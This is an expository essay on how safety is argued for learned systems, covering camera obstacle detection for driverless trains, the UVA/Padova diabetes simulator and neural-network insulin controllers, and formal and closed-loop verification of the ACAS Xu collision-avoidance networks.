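The robustness tests use real photographs altered to imitate dust, droplets, rain or poor light, and the detector must reach a minimum score under each condition. This again assumes that the altered photographs resemble ones taken in those conditions. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis rated them very unlikely. That may be reasonable for a regional train, but it depends on a judgement about attackers and provides no evidence about the network.

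The thresholds in this example are still symbols, and a team of safety, AI and railway experts would have to replace them with numbers. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not estimate the probability of harm. A detector could therefore satisfy every requirement without being shown to meet the 1% target.

For 17 of the 22 concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name methods they consider adequate. These include reviews and documentation, statistical checks of the data, tests on the target hardware, and field trials or running the detector in shadow mode. They set aside one more concern, that the meaning of "obstacle" might change over time, because people will not evolve within the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

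| Concern | Evidence needed | Why it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | Proof that the gap does not undermine the results | Measures of the gap exist, but neither the project nor, as far as its researchers knew, anyone else had shown this sufficiently |
| Unreliability in corner cases | A way to find the corner cases, good results on them, and reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes in service | The project identified no sufficient method |
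| Uncertainty | Control of the different kinds of uncertainty in development, and reliable monitoring in service | The project did not work on this |
| Data drift | A monitor that recognises in real time when conditions change or performance drops | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them |

These four matter more than their number suggests because they bear directly on whether a detector that did well in tests will also do well on the line. They are also why 300 successes with dummies would not settle that question. Many of the other 17 concern whether development was orderly.

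### The University of Bremen model

Gleirscher and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that any single detector is unreliable, so they combine several. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train carries three such modules and brakes as soon as they disagree.

From published results, they conclude that neither kind of channel currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their example. If all the channels fail independently, the calculation is short:

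- One module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles.
- All three miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- With two demands a day, the rate is (2/24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

That is about 300 times better than the paper's limit of 10⁻⁷. A single module would have a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own factors), far above the limit.

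Almost all of the improvement depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose that one demand in 1,000 involves something that all six channels miss, perhaps a dark object at dusk that hardly stands out in any camera image. The rate of missed demands is then at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 800 times the limit, however well the channels do otherwise. To stay within the limit, such cases must make up less than about one demand in 830,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 2.5 million demands without a shared miss, or 3,400 years at two a day. Demonstrating SIL 3 directly would take the same time. A large image collection could supply the cases sooner, but only if it contained the hard ones in the right proportion.

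Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence has to be checked, and they propose a test. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels on which each channel based its answer, and a standard statistical test (chi-squared) is used to check whether the two sets are related. If no relationship is found, they conclude that the channels' misses are independent as well. That conclusion does not follow, because two channels can rely on different parts of a dark figure and both miss it because it is dark. The test could also reject a good pair, since two channels that correctly detect a person will probably both rely on the pixels that show the person. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from the test, and Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume independence by default.

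Bad weather can blind all the cameras at once. The model assumes that at least one channel will then recognise the fog or snow and stop the train. Adding radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), as Gleirscher and colleagues suggest, would make independence more plausible, because these sensors do not fail in the same conditions as cameras.

The team also proposes a way to search for kinds of obstacle that a network has not learned. Testers sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, then draw obstacle images at random from a database until an unknown class of a given frequency would very probably have turned up. They need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a class that makes up one image in 10,000. But the method cannot reveal a kind of obstacle that is missing from the database, which is the corner-case problem that safe.trAIn left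 open.

The calculation also covers only missed obstacles. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal, and a design that stops at any disagreement makes that goal harder to meet. If each of the six channels raised one false alarm every 100 hours, at different times, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

Even if the independence assumption held, the result would not cover a regional passenger train. Gleirscher and colleagues justify their limit partly on the grounds that a freight train endangers few people, and they restrict the model to 120 km/h because they know of no published failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains. They concede that EN 50129, the rail standard for safety-related electronics, allows credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, whereas a trained network's mistakes are systematic. They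 would therefore certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

### Driverless trains on open track in 2026

Driverless trains already run on some open track. Haxthausen and colleagues report that the mining company Rio Tinto has operated unmanned freight trains on a 1,500-kilometre network since 2019, after ten years of work. They consider it much harder to run driverless trains on crowded lines that pass through towns.

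In September 2026, Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners in the AutomatedTrain project reported a demonstration closer to the regional case. A converted Siemens Mireo train started up, left its depot and drove to the departure station without a driver, and it could detect and react to obstacles on the way. Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) called this the first fully automated run on an open rail system. Claij's *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* (2026) disputes this, citing a 2023 Dutch trial in which an empty passenger train drove itself a few kilometres from a yard to Groningen station.

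Runs like these show that the equipment works together, but they are far too few to show how often a detector misses an obstacle. Regular service still needs approval. The AutomatedTrain partners have drawn up common technical requirements and a system architecture, which they hope will become a basis for that approval.

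## The artificial pancreas: a simulator accepted in place of animal trials

An artificial pancreas is a controller that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, whose own pancreas no longer produces it. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* ("in silico" means by computer simulation) gives an estimate of 9.5 million people with the disease worldwide in 2025. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates the dose, and a pump delivers the insulin under the skin.

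Insulin lowers blood glucose, which should stay between about 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Glucose above that range damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over years. Too much insulin does harm much faster, because the brain runs mainly on glucose and holds only a few minutes' supply. An insulin pump has no safe state equivalent to stopping a metro train. Stopping the pump is the right response to low glucose, but a patient who goes without insulin for many hours becomes dangerously ill.

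Delays make the problem harder. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind glucose in the blood. Insulin takes time to get from under the skin into the blood, and more time to act. A controller that reacts strongly to rising glucose after lunch may therefore keep adding insulin before earlier doses take effect. Glucose then falls too far a few hours later, and an insulin-only system can do nothing except stop dosing and wait for glucose to rise.

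### The equations and the virtual patients

Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to test such controllers before any patient used them. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its parts: a model of the patient, a model of sensor errors, and a model of the pump and of insulin's path into the blood. The controller being tested closes the loop between the simulated sensor and pump.

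The patient model, which Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, sets out in full, keeps account of two stores of glucose. Gp is the glucose in the blood and in organs that exchange quickly with it, and Gt is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle:

change in Gp per minute = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

change in Gt per minute = −Uid + k1·Gp − k2·Gt

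EGP is the glucose that the body itself produces, mostly in the liver, and Ra is the glucose arriving from a meal. Uii is the constant consumption of the brain and red blood cells, E is what the kidneys excrete when glucose is very high, and Uid is the consumption of muscle and fat. The k terms move glucose between the two stores. Insulin acts on two of these quantities:

EGP = kp1 − kp2·Gp − kp3·XL

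Uid = (Vm0 + Vmx·X) · Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

X and XL follow the insulin level in the blood with a delay. Each minute, X moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the current rise in insulin. If that fraction were 3% (an invented value), half the effect of a sudden rise would take about 23 minutes to appear. kp3 and Vmx set the patient's insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly a given amount of insulin acts on the liver and on the tissues. Further equations describe how food moves through the stomach and gut, and how insulin moves from the skin to the blood.

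The model has 26 free parameters, and a virtual patient is one set of values for them. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, divided equally into adults, adolescents and children.

Measurements of glucose and insulin alone are not enough to find these values. A moderate rise in glucose after a meal could mean that glucose from the food entered the blood slowly, or that it entered fast and the muscles took it up fast. Both explanations fit the same recording, but they predict different responses to a larger insulin dose, which a new controller might give. To tell them apart, the developers used data from 204 people who had eaten a meal containing one labelled form of glucose while receiving two others by drip. The labels let the developers estimate separately how much glucose came from the food, how much the body produced and how much the tissues used.

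None of the 204 had diabetes, because no comparable data existed for a large group of patients. The developers replaced the body's own insulin production with a pump and adjusted some averages, for example by assuming that people with diabetes produce more glucose at rest. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that they kept the spread of the parameters, and the correlations between them, the same as in healthy adults. They changed averages again to derive the children and adolescents from the adults, then drew each virtual patient at random, so the 100 virtual children are not based on measurements of 100 real ones.

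The sensor model deserves more confidence, because Kovatchev and colleagues could compare it with 56 real sensors on 28 patients. They found no significant difference between the real and simulated errors. They also made each simulated error depend on the one before. A sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high now will probably still read too high in five minutes, so a controller cannot remove the error by averaging readings, as it could if the errors were independent.

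Simulation can also cover accidents that nobody could stage with a patient. In one run, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump jamming at full speed and emptying its 300-unit reservoir at 150 units an hour. Glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient very sensitive to insulin, and the same drop took more than two hours in a very insensitive one. Designers can use these times to decide how soon an alarm must sound. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives other examples, including lost sensor data, large calibration errors and patients who miscount the carbohydrates in a meal.

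The 2008 version left out several things that matter in daily life. Its simulated patients did not exercise, and they responded to insulin the same way at breakfast as at dinner. The simulator also lacked a working model of glucagon, the hormone the body uses to raise glucose when it falls too low.

### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. In April it permitted a human trial of one such controller on the basis of simulation alone. It did so by granting an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers use an unapproved device in a clinical study.

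Kovatchev and colleagues argue that the simulator's 300 virtual people represent the differences between patients better than a small number of animals can. That is plausible, but the simulator only had to be at least as informative as a few animals for deciding whether a supervised trial could begin. They call simulation "a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". They also warn against claiming that the simulator has FDA approval, since the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments.

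Dalla Man and colleagues add that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only, a narrower limit that later users often overlook. The simulator could run a week of meals, but the results would not be realistic because the simulated patients' parameters never changed. In *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (2018), Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the model to a full day.

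The human trials soon exposed a dangerous error in the simulator. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that patients had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients did. The developers responded with the 2013 version, which includes glucagon and makes insulin act more strongly when glucose is low.

Visentin compared the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator with 96 glucose records taken after meals from 24 patients. For each record, all 100 virtual adults received the same meal and insulin as the real patient, and Visentin kept the virtual adult whose glucose curve fitted best. The patients had 37 episodes of low glucose. The best-fitting virtual adults had 19 in the 2008 version and 32 in the 2013 version.

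This comparison favors the simulator because it picks the virtual patient after the outcome is known. A good match shows only that someone in the virtual population resembles the real patient at that meal, not that the simulator can predict what the patient will do. No single virtual adult could match both the dinner and the breakfast of the same person. Even with this advantage and 100 candidates to choose from, the 2008 version produced only about half of the episodes.

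### From hospital trials to Control-IQ

An error of this kind was tolerable in 2008 because the next stage did not depend on the simulator being right. The University of Virginia reported that by June 2009 researchers had tried the system on 20 patients in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. The 24 patients in Visentin's comparison each spent two 22-hour stays in hospital, one with their usual pump treatment and one with the closed loop. Staff took blood samples every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes if glucose was low or about to be. If the controller gave too much insulin, staff were there to notice and give sugar. Later trials took place outside the hospital and lasted for days.

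The largest step was a 2019 randomised trial of Control-IQ, a commercial system from Tandem Diabetes Care. Engineers wrote its controller by hand. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes the trial as the longest randomised study of a closed loop up to that time. It followed 168 people aged 14 or over for six months. One group used Control-IQ and the other used a pump and a glucose sensor without a closed loop, so the comparison isolated the controller's effect fairly well. The share of time that glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the other group. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with low glucose, and everyone completed the study.

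The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019. Another trial compared the system with the same kind of treatment in 101 children aged 6 to 13 over 16 weeks.

Six months was long enough to show a benefit but provided little evidence about rare harm. Even if all 168 people had used the closed loop, the trial would have covered only 84 person-years. By the 3/p rule, a serious event that happened to none of them could still occur as often as once every 28 person-years, which is weak assurance for people who will wear the device for decades.

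Controllers can be observed for longer after approval. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 people who used the system for 12 months. Their time in range rose by more than 10 percentage points within two weeks and stayed there, while readings below 70 mg/dL remained at about 1%. The analysis included only people with a full year of use and enough sensor data, so it excluded those who gave up early. It reports glucose and time in closed loop, which are poor evidence about rare emergencies such as a jammed pump.

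*Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and finds a similar gain of 11.75 points, but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day. The evidence of benefit is therefore stronger for high glucose than for low glucose, which becomes dangerous faster.

### A neural network that copies a controller

The University of Virginia has since tested a neural-network controller against its own advanced experimental controller. *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (University of Virginia, 2024) describes a randomised crossover trial in which fifteen adults used both controllers. Time in the target range was almost identical, but the network needed far less computation, which could let it run on the pump itself.

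The older controller uses model predictive control. It uses equations for the patient's metabolism to forecast glucose under different doses, then picks the dose with the best forecast. It repeats this calculation every few minutes with new readings. The trial's registration, reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, describes the network as an implementation of the same algorithm. So the network was trained to give the dose that the older controller would have given, without computing the forecasts.

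In situation x, which includes recent glucose readings and earlier doses, the old controller gives a dose u(x) and the network gives û(x). If the two doses differ by at most ε in every situation that can arise, the network behaves like the old controller attached to a pump that is off by at most ε. The results of simulations and trials of the old controller then apply to the network too, provided that they would still hold with dosing errors of that size. The new trial needs to test only for problems that the copying introduced.

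The weak point is the claim that the network agrees with its teacher in "every situation". Developers can check the agreement on recorded and simulated days, but the network may depart from its teacher in a situation that neither contains. Fifteen participants are too few to rule this out. Even if none of them had a serious event, the failure-free bound would still allow a risk of 18% per participant. The network also inherits the teacher's errors. If the teacher's equations share a mistake with the simulator's, testing in the simulator will not reveal it in either controller.

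*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a later pilot study by Pryor and colleagues that measured how closely the neural network in a system called AIDANET copies the original algorithm. The network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, and patients do not have to announce their meals. In a retrospective check, 99% of its small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units. The doses were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, perhaps because both controllers stop dosing below that level.

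The average virtual adult in the 2008 simulator needs 47 units of insulin a day, or about 0.16 units every five minutes, so a difference of 0.03 units is roughly a fifth of a typical dose. One such error hardly matters. With a decision every five minutes, the remaining 1% would be about three larger differences a day, and several in the same direction could add up. A retrospective check is also open-loop, so it does not show how the network's own doses would have affected blood glucose.

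In the trial, six adults used AIDANET for a week at home and their usual commercial closed loop for another week. When they used AIDANET without announcing meals, they spent 67.7% of the time in range and 1.6% below 70 mg/dL. Average glucose fell from 168 to 161 mg/dL. The results are encouraging for a system that doses without input about meals, but one week of use by six people cannot show much about safety.

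Other learned components are not trained to imitate an existing controller. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that detects meals from glucose readings and recommends a dose. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes late, and 16.6% of its detections were false. Each false detection could prompt insulin for a meal that nobody ate. Evidence about an older controller does not help assess this risk, because that controller did not have to infer meals from glucose readings.

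*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose doses that earn a higher score. A limiter and model predictive control restrain the network. The paper reports tests on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, and calls the Virginia and Padova simulator FDA-approved, a description Kovatchev and colleagues had warned against. The tests used Simglucose, an open-source version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients, and the FDA's acceptance of the original does not automatically extend to it.

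Reinforcement learning also makes the simulator's accuracy more important. An engineer who writes a dosing rule has medical reasons for it apart from the simulation, but a network that trains on virtual patients will adopt whatever doses work on them, including doses that work only because the virtual patients recover from low glucose too easily. Those doses would also score well in a test on the same virtual patients, so the test would not reveal the problem.

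### How good the simulator has to be

To judge a simulator's credibility for a particular decision, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) developed a method in its standard V&V 40, for "verification and validation". The FDA recognises the standard and built on it in FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, counts nine steps in the draft of that guidance. The central ones are easy to follow with a dosing controller:

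- Question of interest: may a hospital trial with 20 adults begin?
- Context of use: the simulator gives 100 virtual adults one meal each and records how long their glucose stays below 70 mg/dL.
- Model influence: high, because nobody has tested the controller on animals or people.
- Consequence of a wrong decision: moderate, because staff can measure glucose and treat a low.
- Required rigour: this follows from influence and consequence together. The more a decision depends on the model, and the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be.

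That evidence must show that the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and that its results agree with measurements (validation). The measurements must also come from conditions close enough to the intended use. Visentin's comparison can serve as validation here, since it covers adults after single meals. When real glucose was normal or high, more than 99% of the readings from both versions were accurate or harmlessly wrong. When it was low, the figure was 41% for the 2008 version and 86% for the 2013 version. The older simulator was therefore credible for questions about high glucose but not for this one.

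Suppose the team will begin the trial only if the virtual patients spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL. In Visentin's comparison, real patients spent 4.0% of the time there, while their virtual counterparts in the 2008 simulator spent 2.5% on the same meals and insulin. If that ratio held generally, a controller that scored 3% in the simulator would produce 4.8% in real patients, so the team would have to lower its limit to about 2.5%. The 2013 version's virtual patients spent 6.2% of the time below 70 mg/dL, so it overestimates this time, which is the safer error.

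The answer changes with the decision, even for the same controller and simulator:

| Decision | Model influence | Consequence of a mistake | What the simulator must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two settings to develop further | High | Low: wasted work | The order of the two settings |
| Whether to begin a hospital trial | High | Moderate: staff can intervene | How often and how fast glucose falls after a meal |
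| Whether to sell the system for home use | Lower, if a long human trial supports it | Severe: a patient may be asleep and alone | Nights, exercise, illness and changes over months |
| How soon an alarm must warn of a jammed pump | High: nobody can stage it | Severe | The fall in glucose in the most sensitive patients |

The last decision is the hardest to support. Human trials can take over much of the burden for home use, but for the jammed pump the simulator has to carry it almost alone. (The UN's rules on automated driving require comparable evidence about driving simulators.)

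The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that it does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. A company can still use the guidance to justify testing a neural-network controller on the Virginia and Padova equations, because the model being assessed is the simulated patient. If it replaced those equations with a patient model learned from sensor records, it would need another basis for trusting the results.

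### Updates agreed in advance

Test results for learned software may not apply to a retrained version. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, explained in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer submits the plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

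A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For a dosing network, a plan might allow retraining when a new glucose sensor comes out. It could require the new version to match the old one's doses on stored recordings to within 0.03 units, and to cause no more low glucose in the virtual patients than the old one did. It would also cover what happens if the new sensor reads too high at night. Extending the system to toddlers would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

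Such a plan forces the manufacturer to choose its tests before it knows the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. But every later version then depends on those tests. If a plan had relied on the 2008 simulator to check for low glucose, a new version that caused more low glucose could have passed, because that simulator missed about half of the episodes. Under a more cautious plan, the manufacturer would also release each new version to a small group of users first and compare their sensor readings with those from the old version.

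## ACAS Xu: formal verification of a neural network that avoids collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) family, a planned successor to TCAS, which large airliners worldwide must carry. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises the aircraft it protects (the ownship) whether to turn, which way and how sharply.

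Instead of writing the turning rules by hand, ACAS Xu's designers described encounters as a decision problem with uncertain outcomes and had a computer work out the best advisory for each of a very large number of situations. The resulting table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on computers certified for flight. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The version with 45 small networks takes up less than three megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*).

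A table has a finite number of entries, so an engineer can check each one. A network also gives answers for all the points between those entries, so the 1.5 million simulated encounters used to evaluate the system cannot rule out a bad answer at a point nobody tried. Unlike the proofs for Line 14, any proof about the network also has to start from the finished weights.

### Inputs and outputs

The system works with seven quantities:

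| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | Full circle |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's | Full circle |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the two lose vertical separation | Nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds |
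| Previous advisory | Five values |

The last two variables select one of 45 networks (9 × 5), which takes the other five as inputs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score and repeats the whole calculation every second. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters set by training.

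### How Reluplex checks a property

Each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results to get a number z. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

Once it is known which units are on, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can then determine whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

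To prove a property, the researcher searches for an input that violates it. For the property "never clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead", a violation is an input where the intruder is directly ahead and clear of conflict has the lowest score. If the search rules out every such input, the property holds.

A network with two units is enough to show the search, adapted here from an example by Katz and colleagues. It has one input x, and:

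h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is that y stays below 1.5. The search looks for an x with y ≥ 1.5.

1. Each unit's output can be at most 1, so y can be at most 2. This bound is too loose to settle the question.
2. Assume that the first unit is on. Then x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x. But −x is then zero or negative, so h₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. No violation is possible here.
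3. Assume that the first unit is off. Then x ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, so y = h₂ = −x, which is again at most 1.

No case remains, so the property holds for all infinitely many values of x. The two units have four possible on/off patterns, but splitting on the first unit was enough, because fixing it also fixed the second. On a large network, this effect accounts for almost all of the work saved.

Reluplex also avoids splitting where it can. It stores z and the output of each unit as two separate variables and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. For example, it can check whether some x between 0 and 1 gives y ≥ 0.5 in the same network. All variables start at zero. Raising y to 0.5 breaks the last equation, so the algorithm raises h₁ to 0.5. Now h₁ doesn't match its z, so the algorithm raises z to 0.5 too, which forces x to 0.5. The second unit's z becomes −0.5, and its output is still correctly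 zero. All the constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting. Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to fix all the others.

### Ten properties, ten days

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The running times add up to about ten days, not counting the searches that ran out of time.

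| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Similar situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never clear of conflict | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 |
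| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in one region, such as "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved | 89 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: only clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |

The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network and the original table disagreed. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

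The 35 violations of property 2, however, were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The judgment may well be right, but it means that nobody required the property as written. People therefore still have to decide whether a property is a good one after a verifier shows that a network violates it.

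Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong. For speed, Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It measures the accumulated error every few thousand steps and rebuilds its equations if the error gets too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### The verifiers of 2025 and 2026

Verification no longer takes ten days. Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has compared verification tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties, in 186 pairs of a property and a network, and each tool now has a limit of 116 seconds per pair.

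*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in its final ranking, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen. The largest network in both years had 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN won both times, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It computes a range for the output of every unit, as in step 1 of the example, splits cases where the ranges are too loose, and uses graphics processors to handle many cases at once. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

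Network size overstates this progress. Each question about the network with 138 million parameters concerns small changes to the pixels of one photograph, while an ACAS Xu property covers a whole region of possible encounters.

The verifiers can also be wrong. In 2026 the competition's organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. If a tool wrongly reports a property as proved, the organisers normally find out only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so some errors may go unnoticed. Two sets of test problems now reduce this risk by including violations that the designers planted or know to exist. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

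### From single decisions to whole encounters

Each of the ten properties restricts a single decision, and none is about collisions. An encounter may involve more than a hundred decisions in a row, from several networks.

It is easy to invent a controller that satisfies properties 3 and 4 and still crashes. For example, a controller that alternates between weak left and weak right turns every second satisfies both properties because it never reports "clear of conflict", but the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. Proving more properties of this kind would rule out more of this behaviour, but somebody has to think of each one, and none of them describes where the aircraft ends up.

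Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed easy conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. The real system would have to handle much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

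An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally when no vertical separation is left, which is called a near mid-air collision. Simulating forward from every possible start would mean following a vast number of encounters, nearly all of them harmless. Bak and Tran worked backward from the collisions instead, a technique called backward reachability:

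1. Divide all the unsafe states into small groups, by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This is simple geometry, because the turn rate is known and constant within that second.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and discard the ones in which they would have given a different advisory from the one assumed.
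4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that group. If a remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it is the start of a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.

Step 3 would normally require a tool like Reluplex, since each group contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding the state to a grid before it enters the network. This leaves finitely many possible inputs, and one can run the network on each. However, the analysis then applies to the rounded system, and the original may behave differently. So whenever they found an unsafe encounter, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay was safe, they made the grid finer and searched again.

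The first search usually needed less than a minute to find an unsafe encounter, and the replays on the original networks ended in near-collisions too. In one case, the ownship is slow and the intruder fast, and the turn advisory comes too late even though the system issues it as soon as the intruder is in range. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the system causes the near-collision. The intruder is catching up from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from its path when the system commands a turn back into that path. Properties 3 and 4 could not have exposed this, because they concern intruders directly ahead.

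A third encounter lasts 159 seconds and involves a much slower intruder. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder's direction passes from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A proof that small changes to the inputs leave the advisory unchanged would not rule out such a fault, because going from −180 to +180 is the largest change that input can make.

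Random simulation found much less than the backward search. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, drawn evenly from the whole range of speeds and directions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. With the vertical separation shrinking during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. By the 3/p rule, a batch with none would correctly show that such near-collisions happen in fewer than two encounters per million, but not that they never happen or where to look for them. None of the 150 million encounters at equal altitude produced a near-collision with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882.

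The same method proved the rounded system safe under a narrower condition, in which the ownship always flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But even 1,000 feet per second, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than an airliner cruises. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the method again found a near-collision in the system using the original networks.

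These results concern the networks that compress an early prototype, and do not show that the table has the same faults. They do show that a controller can satisfy a long list of proved properties and still steer an aircraft into danger under ideal conditions. This seems to me the most important finding about ACAS Xu for anyone who wants to rely on proofs about a learned policy.

### What a closed-loop proof still assumes

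The safety proof for fast aircraft checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet in that time. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran point out that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time, though this would enlarge the sets of states.

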